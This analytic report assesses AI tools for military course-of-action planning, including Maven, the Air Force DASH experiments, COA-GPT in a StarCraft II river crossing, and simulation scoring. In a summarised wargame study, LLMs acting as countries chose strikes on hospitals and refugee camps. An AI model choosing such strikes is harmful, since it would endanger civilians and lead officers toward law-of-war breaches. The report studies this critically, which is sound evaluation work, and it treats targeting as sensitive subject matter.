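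During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. There is less evidence that it also wrote COAs. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said Maven can go through intelligence reports and draft summaries or potential COAs, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists creating and testing COAs among Maven's tools, separately from matching weapons to targets. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said LLMs can help analysts develop possible COAs.

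Maven can therefore probably draft a COA on request. There is no public information on how often staffs ask for one or whether commanders use the results. The spokesperson reported a peak of about 20 billion tokens a day, but that count doesn't show how much of the usage was for COAs rather than for other tasks such as summarizing intelligence.

The best-known evaluation of Maven concerns targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a highly regarded targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. If that comparison is fair, Maven saves a great deal of labour. But a targeting cell can process targets quickly even if hitting them does not help win the campaign, whereas a COA has to set out actions that do.

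In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley says the Iran war showed a need for better ways to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. At that rate, someone has to work out which weapons will run short and what to save them for. A tool that ranks weapons for one strike at a time won't do that. The Pentagon now wants to bring supply data, readiness and simulation into Maven, which would at least put the relevant facts in one place.

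NATO's operational headquarters committed to its own, newer version of Maven in April 2025. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) presented the deal as a purchase for planning. The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's communications agency certified that it met the headquarters' requirements, and a security board cleared it for the classified network. It can run models from several companies, including Meta and France's Mistral AI.

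Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) leaves out the word "technical" when it reports that Maven achieved full operational capability. The omission matters because meeting a list of requirements shows that the software does what NATO ordered, but not that it helps headquarters plan better. About 550 people at the Joint Warfare Centre have used Maven in exercises, and the centre's commander describes using it in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 to automate scripting and the opposing force's responses. Those uses help the people who run an exercise. A good automated enemy could also make COA testing tougher, but somebody else would still have to supply the COA.

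### Chatbots and smaller American projects

An officer can ask any general chatbot for a COA, so this use is the hardest to track. In March 2025 the Center for Army Lessons Learned published guidance on two military tools, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, titled *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025). Pharathikoune presents CamoGPT mainly as an aid for maintenance and supply, and suggests using NIPRGPT to analyse and compare proposed COAs. One sample prompt asks for a route planning strategy for a battalion moving through mountains to find the enemy. The prompt mentions terrain, enemy activity and logistics but includes no data on them, so the answer could only be generic unless the user added the details. Pharathikoune tells users to have an expert check every response.

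The Pentagon's main portal for AI tools is now GenAI.mil, which offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. More than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months, according to a Pentagon statement cited by Fudan University, but fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI in June 2026. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) found it unclear whether the work they produced with it was any good. Some of that work may well include COAs, but neither usage figure measures how much.

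Several smaller projects test parts of the planning process. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, software teams had two weeks to build planning aids that could generate options (Breaking Defense, 2025). In August 2024, the Army called for proposals for an LLM that analyses COAs, offering up to $2 million (U.S. Army, *Large Language Model (LLM) Course of Action Analysis (COAA)*, 2024). At the Command and General Staff College, another group used LLMs in staff wargaming (Small Wars Journal, *Accelerating Decision-Making*, 2026). *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2025) describes a tool that automates much of the work of designing and running wargames.

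The Army's prototypes for its next command-and-control system are further from COA generation. At Fort Carson in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to search sensor data and nominate targets, after which the commander decides whether to fire. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) also notes that a headquarters in the rear has almost unlimited storage and computing power, while a unit in a foxhole has neither. A COA tool that works well at headquarters may therefore be too large to run at the front.

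### Outside the United States

Public evidence from other countries is much weaker, and some of it concerns research that there is no sign troops have used. Britain's clearest example is the CAE/Dstl assistant described by Price and colleagues, which generates COAs far smaller than a brigade's plan. South Korea's most detailed public design, by Park and colleagues, has not been built.

In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa to assess LLMs in the various jobs of professional wargaming (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *From Strategy to Code*, 2025). A separate NATO research group studies military applications of LLMs and tracks new commercial models.

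RUSI mentions Israel's use of AI for targeting in Gaza and includes China among the countries that have made AI part of their targeting work, but neither remark is evidence of software that writes COAs. Scale AI warns in a white paper that China is building "command brains" to shorten American decision times. That may be true, but the warning is part of the company's argument for buying American systems faster. A claim about Chinese COA generation would need support from Chinese technical papers or procurement records.

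### The age of the tested models

Most published tests of COA generation used models from 2023 to 2025. Goecks and Waytowich used GPT-4 Turbo, while Price and colleagues used o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o. By October 2026, other researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra on mission analysis, a related task. Published tests lag behind new models partly because papers take time to publish. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) put questions to a version of Microsoft Copilot whose training data ended in October 2023. They presented the work in May 2025 and posted it online that November, two years after the training cutoff.

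Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon fields new models faster than it can evaluate them. To show how unreliable current models are, they cite a benchmark in which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark was published in April 2025, sixteen months before their article, so its figures can't describe the models that the Pentagon was adopting in the summer of 2026.

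Their main argument still holds. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and a test that takes a year to design, run and publish can't keep up with that. The first demonstrations of the department's priority AI projects might have supplied some evidence, but the department missed its July deadline for them.

Soldiers don't always have the newest model on the market. Few models run on classified networks, and Anthropic's Claude was the first from a leading company to do so. It powered Maven's language features. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on Claude's use, and the day before the Iran war began, the president ordered agencies to stop using it within six months. American forces reportedly still used it through Maven in the war. An evaluator therefore has to find out which model a headquarters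 is running. If the model is old, an old test may still describe it fairly well, but if the headquarters has just changed supplier, there may be no relevant test.

Whether an old failure still matters depends on its cause. Newer models may no longer misread data or contradict themselves, but confirming this requires a new test. Failures caused by missing information are more likely to persist. A stronger model given the CAE/Dstl assistant's prompt still couldn't locate the site's main entrance, though it might be more likely to indicate that the information was missing. Sometimes the test itself caused the failure, as with the ten-step limit that hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on map questions.

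Old successes are somewhat more likely to still hold, since a newer model will usually do at least as well. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did not beat the much older DeepSeek-V3 at planning air strikes, and a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1's briefs. Success also depends on the combination of model, prompt and tools, and a prompt that developers tuned for GPT-4 Turbo may work less well with its successor. The human baseline also becomes outdated, because beating a staff that worked without AI meant more in 2024 than it does now that officers have their own chatbots.

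Testing the old and new models on the same scenarios, with the same scoring, would settle much of this. Some of the scenarios should be new and unpublished, because Goecks and Waytowich published their full prompt in early 2024. Later models may have seen that river crossing in training, so a better score on it could partly reflect memorization. COA-GPT's interchangeable parts should make the comparison easy to run, but under the 30-day rule someone would have to repeat it for nearly every major release.

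## Checking plans for feasibility and legality

Before judging whether a plan would win, a staff has to know whether its forces could carry it out and whether it is legal. Software can do much of the feasibility check and a smaller part of the legal one. The best-known test of such tools is the US Air Force's DASH series. In its widely quoted result, 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent for human crews. The Air Force has published too little about the test to show how well this result would generalise to other crews and tasks.

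### What software can check

Suppose a plan sends an aircraft to bomb a target 1,000 km away. The aircraft has 9 tonnes of usable fuel, burns 3 tonnes an hour and flies at 800 km an hour. The round trip takes two and a half hours and uses 7.5 tonnes, so the aircraft lands with 1.5 tonnes left and the plan passes. Now suppose a storm closes the home airfield, and the nearest alternative is another 600 km away. Getting there takes 2.25 tonnes, so the plan fails, but a program without weather data would still pass it.

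This kind of error occurred in the Air Force's experiments. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force hadn't supplied weather variables, which a human planner would have considered unprompted. An automatic check shows only that a plan is feasible under the facts and rules the checker uses.

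| Check | What software can settle | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and range | Whether the aircraft can get there and back with a reserve | Whether a thinner reserve is worth the risk |
| Weapons | Whether a weapon is in stock, in range and suited to the target | Whether its test results will hold against this enemy |
| Timing | Whether the actions fit together in the right order | How much slack to leave for delays |
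| Doctrine and rules of engagement | Clear breaches, such as a missing approval | Rules that conflict, and justified exceptions |
| Law | Strikes on listed protected sites, or civilian harm above a set level | Whether a target is military and whether the harm is excessive |

The calculations are simple, but their assumptions may be wrong. If one missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a target, two have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3²), provided they fail independently. If the enemy has a jammer that defeats the first missile, it will probably defeat the second too, so the true chance is much closer to 70 per cent.

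A program can only check what a plan specifies. COA-GPT's plans contain no times, so a program can't check their timing. Rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, are easier to code than most doctrine because they are written as permissions and prohibitions. But the rules can change during an operation, so software should check a plan again just before units carry it out.

### The DASH experiments

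DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. An Air Force model breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management (directing forces during an operation). DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains that each DASH round that year covered one of three consecutive decisions: whether something should become a target, which weapon suits it best, and what else has to happen for the operation to work.

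In each round, battle managers work through a scenario with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then have up to two weeks to write tools, which they try out on similar scenarios while the battle managers give feedback.

The first round took place in April 2025. In the official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that crews with the tools made decisions seven times as fast on average. The tools made errors about as often as people did.

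Six companies and a team of military coders took part in DASH 2 in July. Their tools had to rank the available weapons and other systems for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, with recommendations arriving in under ten seconds. Accuracy was again on par with humans'.

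An error rate "on par" with that of humans may not be good, because the Air Force didn't publish the human error rate. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management programme, said the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), was a plan that used the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, an error that is hard for a reviewer to spot. About 70 per cent of one company's options were valid, and the Air Force estimated that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. By that estimate, one fault caused at least two thirds of the tool's errors. Developers can repair such a fault quickly, but until they do, it affects a large share of the options.

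DASH 3, held in September 2025, was the first round to focus on generating COAs. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and the crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools produced COAs in under a minute and accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and force mix. It found that 97 per cent of the best tool's COAs were "viable and tactically valid". The human crews typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

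These COAs are much smaller than a brigade's. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after their base was damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. For a strike, the tool starts with a weapon already matched to a target and adds any support needed, such as refuelling or jamming.

### What the 97 per cent compares

The published accounts don't identify who judged viability or give the criteria. DefenseScoop reports that the squadron that hosts DASH also analyses the results, so the organisers probably had a large part in the judging. The criteria could matter a lot. If the judges failed a COA for any missing detail, a tool that fills in every field would have an advantage over a crew writing in shorthand under pressure.

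The accounts also don't mention blind grading, in which judges don't know whether a person or a machine wrote a plan. Blind grading would have been possible, as an earlier test of a planning program called CADET shows. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes how researchers put human and machine plans into the same visual style and assigned them at random to nine officers, who gave both about the same grades.

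The Air Force hasn't published the scores of the other six tools in DASH 3. Reporting only the best score inflates the result, even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each had a true viability rate of 85 per cent and the judges looked at 30 COAs from each. The best tool would then score about 93 per cent on average, just by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but a buyer of the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse next time. It would also be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, but the Air Force gave only one figure for all the crews.

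The crews were also working on unfamiliar problems. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind DASH, says that most crew members had trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. He adds that one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, that the crews used unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data, and that the organisers deliberately put them under stress. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the crews also included senior people, so the 48 per cent score came from crews of mixed experience working outside their usual jobs.

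Both the crews and the AI tools received about 20 pages of documents before the experiment, including spreadsheets showing how well missiles and jammers work. The crews forgot or misremembered some of this when they had to decide quickly. The best tools didn't, partly because people had prepared the material for them. The company whose software achieved the 97 per cent result had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents for its software. The reported time of under a minute doesn't include that work. In a real operation, new reports keep arriving in inconsistent formats, and someone would have to convert them. The comparison would have been better if the crews had received the same cleaned-up tables.

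DASH 3 is therefore decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people at applying a long briefing to an unfamiliar problem, which is useful because such problems are common in war. It is much weaker evidence that the tool would beat an experienced crew on a familiar problem. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 48 per cent figure may also understate the crews' usefulness, because a commander needs only one viable option. If a crew offers three COAs and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one is viable 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.52³). With five options, this rises to 96 per cent. But the options probably aren't independent. A crew that gets a missile's range wrong may repeat the mistake in all three, and if the options are always either all viable or all unviable, the chance stays at 48 per cent. The commander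 also has to recognise which option is viable.

### Speed and the cost of review

The claim that AI plans "400 times faster" is Breaking Defense's own calculation from two figures that Claude gave for DASH 2. Human staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, and the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The ratio depends on what one divides by:

| Comparison | Human staff | AI tools | Ratio |
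|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per option | 320 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Seconds for the whole set | 960 | 8 | 120 |
| Seconds for the whole set, plus an assumed one-minute check of each option | 1,140 | 608 | 1.9 |

The figure of 400 is correct as a rate of production, but a commander waiting for a first set of options gets it 120 times sooner. If someone has to check every option, most of the advantage disappears.

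Other speed figures from the same round are hard to reconcile with these. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Ohlund said the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast and produced thirty times as many solutions. But if the machines took ten seconds and the crews 16 minutes, the machines were 96 times as fast. At three options per 16 minutes, a crew would produce about 11 an hour, and thirty times that is roughly 340, far below the 6,000 from each of the two companies. The Air Force hasn't explained the differences, but the smaller ratios may be averages over all the tools, or they may include the time people took to use them.

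For DASH 3 the claim was "up to 90% faster". If this means 90 per cent less time, 19 minutes becomes 1.9 minutes, which is ten times as fast. A tool that needs under a minute would save about 95 per cent or more, so the 90 per cent figure may include something besides the tool's running time. The earlier claim of "400 times faster" is a saving of 99.75 per cent per option. The two claims seem to measure different things, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline between rounds.

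Checking the options is the larger problem. Six thousand options for 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 are invalid, and even at 97 per cent, nine would be. The crew doesn't know which ones. At a minute per option, an officer would need five hours to read the options for one problem and 100 hours for all 20.

No officer would read every option, and the DASH 2 tools ranked their options so that crews could start at the top. This works if bad options rank low, but missing information can raise their rank. A route through a storm is shorter and uses less fuel than a route around it, so a tool without weather data will tend to rank it higher. The top of the list may then have more bad options than the rest.

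An automatic checker can raise the share of valid options. Suppose 210 of 300 options are valid, and the checker catches 90 per cent of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. It passes 189 good options and 9 bad ones, which raises validity from 70 to about 95 per cent. However, the checker needs information that the generator lacks. If neither has weather data, the checker will miss every error that the weather causes, and a second copy of the same software would add very little.

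Ohlund argues for generating large numbers of COAs because machines can explore many while commanders execute only some, which keeps options open as the situation develops. This is reasonable if the software sorts them. But a large count doesn't show that the options are meaningfully different. Ten aircraft, six weapons and five support packages make 300 combinations, many of which would fail the staff's test of being distinguishable. The number of viable and distinct options per problem would be more informative, but the Air Force hasn't published it.

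### Whether the tools were generative models

The Air Force hasn't disclosed what kind of software the teams built, but some teams probably used LLMs. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first round's tools as "agentic AI". After DASH 3, Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, and warned that LLMs may not have learned military jargon and acronyms. However, an LLM may only have read the documents while other software built the COAs.

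Conventional software could have done the second part. A program that tries combinations of aircraft and weapons can easily produce 6,000 ranked options in an hour, although many parallel LLM calls could too. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a COA generator for ground combat that searches systematically for better starting configurations and simulates the results. Until the Air Force names the method behind the 97 per cent, the figure isn't evidence about how well language models plan.

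### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three decisions in an experiment called MASH. The software recommended actions against a target, matched weapons to them and then built COAs, using tools from different companies at each step. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* also reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of COAs during the second week, but gives no viability rate. The team had a week's practice by then, which may explain some of the improvement. The crews also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This setup is useful for improving the software, but it does not test it independently.

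Errors compound across steps. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time, independently, and no later step catches a mistake, the final COA is right 73 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, if each of the 13 battle management decisions is right 97 per cent of the time, all of them are right 67 per cent of the time. The whole process can therefore be fairly unreliable even when individual steps score high. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

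In the latest round, held in July 2026, teams again built tools to recommend actions and generate COAs, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, and Ohlund said they wanted problems with no perfect answer. Both changes make the test more realistic, but problems with no perfect answer also make viability harder to score, since competent judges may disagree on which trade-offs are acceptable. The article describes software that showed crews and companies their performance data during the trials, but gives no figures for speed or viability. DASH 3 is still the only round with a published comparison of human and machine viability rates for COAs.

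### Legal risk

The factors Henley lists for the DASH 3 tools don't include the law of war. The judges may have considered it under "tactically valid", but there is no way to tell. A separate study tests legal risk directly, but with general-purpose chatbots rather than the Air Force's tools.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) starts from three principles in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means that forces may attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires planners to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. These duties bind people, not software, so the study measures how often following a model's advice would lead an officer towards a breach.

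Drinkall had each model play six unnamed countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to military strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets such as an airbase, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power facility, and five on civilian sites such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 thirty times each, with ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

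The first two metrics count civilian and dual-use strikes per run. The other two measure expected civilian deaths, one as the average over all these strikes and the other for the deadliest strike in each run. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of deaths (5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital), averaged from three historical events.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
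|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so in significantly more runs than either of the others, but the models didn't differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The region had little effect on civilian strikes. Average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a single-decision test could have missed the worst behaviour. The six countries were also reacting to one another's attacks, which may have caused part of the rise.

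Civilian strikes came in clusters. All 27 of Gemini 2.5's civilian strikes occurred in five of its 30 runs. An evaluator who ran it only five times would have had a 40 per cent chance of seeing none. A short demonstration without a breach is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

The setup probably encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the available actions were strikes. No human players went through the same scenario, so the study can't show whether the models were worse than people. All three models are also well behind current ones. The models chose national actions from a menu, which is a different task from drafting a COA for a staff. A real planning tool could also exclude refugee camps from the available options.

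The remaining legal questions are harder, and the benchmark mostly doesn't test them. It labels each target in advance, whereas a planner must decide whether a particular port or airport is a military objective that day. The law has no "dual-use" category, so a power station is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The benchmark estimates expected deaths but not military advantage, so it covers only one side of the proportionality comparison. It also can't detect whether a plan takes precautions, because a strike on a railway station scores 30 whether the station is crowded or empty.

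Fixed limits on civilian deaths have a similar weakness. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Drinkall, a strike estimated to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Software can easily compare an estimate with such a limit, but the result only determines who must approve the strike, not whether it is lawful. A strike expected to kill ten civilians could be illegal if the gain were trivial, while one expected to kill 35 might be lawful if the advantage were great enough.

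### Viable plans that are still unlawful or poor

A plan can pass every fuel, weapon and timing check and still be unlawful. Suppose an aircraft can destroy a bridge at noon or at three the next morning, and the enemy's supply trucks won't need it until dawn. Both plans are feasible and achieve the same result. If the road is full of civilian cars at noon and nearly empty at night, the noon strike probably breaches the duty of precaution. A checker that looks at one plan at a time can't detect this, because the breach depends on a better alternative being available. A tool that generates many options could help if it estimates civilian harm for each one and someone compares them.

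Plans that are viable on their own may also be impossible together. Suppose three crews each choose a COA that requires refueling two aircraft, and all three rely on the same tanker, which can refuel only four. Each COA passes its own check, but together they require refueling six aircraft. A viability rate that scores one COA at a time would count all three as successes. With 20 problems open at once, as in DASH 2, the tools would have to check all the chosen plans together and recheck them whenever a crew changed its plan.

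A lawful plan with enough fuel may still be a bad one. It might use the last long-range missiles on a minor target, or take a route the enemy has learned to expect. The second fault depends on how the enemy responds, which a fixed list of checks doesn't simulate.

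## Scoring plans in simulated battles

Researchers test how a plan would fare against an enemy by running it in a simulator. Each run is called a rollout. The researchers enter the plan, the terrain and both sides' forces, and the simulator records who moved, fired and died. Software usually reduces this record to a score. Rollouts take few resources, so researchers can test every candidate plan, including those a commander would have rejected.

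### COA-GPT in Operation TigerClaw

The most fully described test of this kind for an LLM planner is the one that Goecks and Waytowich ran on COA-GPT. They used Operation TigerClaw, the river crossing to Objective Lion, which Army researchers had already built as a custom StarCraft II map. The forces are:

| Unit type | Friendly | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | 9 | 0 |
| Mechanised infantry | 3 | 12 |
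| Infantry | 0 | 1 |
| Artillery | 0 | 2 |
| Mortar | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-armour | 0 | 1 |
| Aviation | 2 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 17 |

The game's built-in AI controls the enemy with a short script. Ground units move to fixed positions covering the three main crossings and fire at anything that comes within range, while the one aircraft patrols the same crossings on a fixed route. In the published script, the enemy never counterattacks or shifts its defences once it sees where the attack is coming. COA-GPT also received the position of every enemy unit in its prompt, so its plans never had to allow for an ambush.

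Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with one human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and with four AI baselines from earlier work. The baselines used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score. Two learned from scratch, and two followed a curriculum built from a single human demonstration. The curriculum method needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles.

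For each variant of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five COAs and ran each one ten times. With text alone and no human comments, COA-GPT's average score beat all four AI baselines, while the variant given a satellite image did only as well as the earlier methods. Scores rose after the two rounds of scripted comments, and the best variant then scored 3.4 per cent below the expert's average.

The scores also varied less after each round, which is unsurprising because every COA got the same tactical direction. A comment that works once against this enemy will probably keep working because the enemy always defends the same places.

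COA-GPT's variants lost more friendly units than the baselines did, while destroying about as many enemy units. The human expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

Reinforcement learning may also be a weak baseline. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with conventional optimisation at planning routes through enemy air defences. The AI typically did worse, although it could respond better when threats changed. TigerClaw's baselines don't include a conventional optimiser, which might have done well against an enemy that stays put.

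### What the score counts

The listed terms of the TigerClaw score come to:

score = 10 × (bridge crossings − retreats + enemy losses − friendly losses)

A unit retreats when it goes back over a bridge it has already crossed. Subtracting retreats is sensible because a plan could otherwise earn points for moving a tank back and forth over the same bridge.

Very different battles can get the same score. A force that makes 14 crossings, destroys 12 enemy units and loses 6 of its own scores 10 × (14 + 12 − 6) = 200. A force that makes 10 crossings, destroys 11 enemy units and loses 1 also scores 200. Most commanders would care whether they lost six of their 16 units or only one. If losses counted double, the scores would be 140 and 190.

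The listed terms don't reward seizing Objective Lion either, although that is the mission's goal. A force that crosses the river, wins the fight near the bridges and stops there can score as well as one that goes on to take Lion. The other two published measures, friendly and enemy casualties, don't show whether the force reached Lion. The formula also penalises caution, since a commander who holds two units in reserve on the near bank gives up 20 points.

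This helps explain how COA-GPT scored so close to an expert who did better on both kinds of casualties. Unless the differences in casualties were tiny, COA-GPT made up for them by getting more units across the river. The published averages appear only in charts, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the expert averaged 200 points. The gap would then be 6.8 points, or about two thirds of a unit's value. If the expert also lost three fewer units on average, COA-GPT's forces must have averaged at least 2.3 more net crossings than the expert's to finish that close.

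The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the formula gave both sides another 100 points for taking Lion, the same 6.8-point gap would shrink from 3.4 to 2.3 per cent, even if the fighting were identical. Average crossings, kills and losses, and the share of rollouts in which the force took Lion, would be more useful than the total score.

### Fifty rollouts of five plans

Each variant's average comes from 50 rollouts, but these are not 50 independent tests of COA-GPT, because ten rollouts of the same COA share its strengths and mistakes. For example, a COA that sends the tanks over a badly chosen bridge does so in all ten rollouts.

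Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between COAs, as opposed to luck within one COA. With five COAs and ten rollouts of each:

n_eff = 50 / (1 + 9ρ)

| ρ | Effective number of independent tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5 |

Goecks and Waytowich don't report ρ, but it is probably high. They note that StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, apart from a little randomness in weapon speed, and conclude that their results vary because the COAs differ. At ρ = 0.9, the 50 rollouts give about as much information as five and a half independent ones.

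The difference matters when comparing methods. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. With 50 independent tests, the standard error of the average would be 5.7 points, and chance would be unlikely to produce a 20-point lead over a fixed benchmark. With the equivalent of only 5.5 independent tests, the standard error would be 17 points, and chance could easily produce the same lead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns generally that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are, even when the average is usable.

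COA-GPT writes a plan in seconds, so the researchers could easily have fixed this problem by generating 50 COAs and running each one once, which would have taken the same number of simulated battles. Repeated runs of a single COA are still useful to a commander who wants to know how much that plan depends on luck.

Even 50 separate COAs would all address one problem on one map. The human baseline is similarly limited because one expert played all 15 games, which show how much that person's results vary but almost nothing about how other experts would perform.

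### A plan compared with a player

The 3.4 per cent gap is between a plan written by COA-GPT and live play by an expert, who never wrote a plan. The expert steered the units with a mouse and keyboard for the whole battle, using the same two types of command as COA-GPT. COA-GPT's units had only their opening orders. If three tanks ran into heavy fire at a bridge, the expert could pull them back and try another bridge, while COA-GPT's tanks kept going. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this explains COA-GPT's higher losses, and they are probably right.

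COA-GPT's opening orders beat the reinforcement-learning agents on average, even though those agents could adjust throughout the battle, which makes its result more impressive in one way. However, adjusting helps less against an enemy that does nothing unexpected. Orders fixed at the start would probably do much worse against an enemy that, for example, moved its artillery overnight.

To test planning fairly, several officers would write one command per unit before the battle, and the game would carry out their plans and COA-GPT's in the same way. A fair test of command would let both sides issue new orders during the battle. The two tests could give different results because good plans often prepare for changes, for example by keeping a reserve that the commander can send wherever it is needed. Without new orders, the reserve sits idle unless the plan specified when and where to use it,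 and the simulator scores the plan as if those units were wasted.

### Whether the simulated fighting is realistic

A score also depends on how the simulator decides who kills whom. The oldest mathematical approach is a pair of attrition equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If A and B are the numbers of units on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one unit of each kind destroys its enemies, then:

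dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, where A and B are the numbers of units on each side and a and b are the effectiveness of each side's individual units. If 100 units fight 60 of equal quality until one side is gone, the larger force wins with √(100² − 60²) = 80 units left.

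The result is sensitive to the kill rates. If each of the 60 units is twice as effective, the larger force still wins but keeps only 53 units. If each is three times as effective, the larger force loses. An analyst who gets the kill rate wrong can recommend an attack that fails. The equations also leave out morale, surprise and the decision to retreat.

Newer simulators usually model individual shots instead, but someone still has to supply the odds. In the air-strike simulator that Huang and colleagues used, the chance of a hit falls steadily with distance, reaching zero at the weapon's maximum range. When escorting fighters attack an air-defence unit, the unit fires more slowly and less accurately for a set time. Both rules are reasonable, but they may not be accurate for a particular missile crew.

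One way to test a combat simulator is to recreate a past battle and compare the simulated losses with the real ones. J. H. Engel did this in 1954 for the battle of Iwo Jima, using Lanchester's equations, and the calculated American strength closely matched the daily records. But Engel had estimated the kill rates from the same battle, so the fit shows that the equations can describe Iwo Jima afterwards, which is much easier than predicting it. In a stronger test, the analyst would set the rates beforehand from weapons trials or other battles. Even then, each battle shows the outcome of only one plan, so the comparison can't directly confirm that the simulator ranks two plans correctly.

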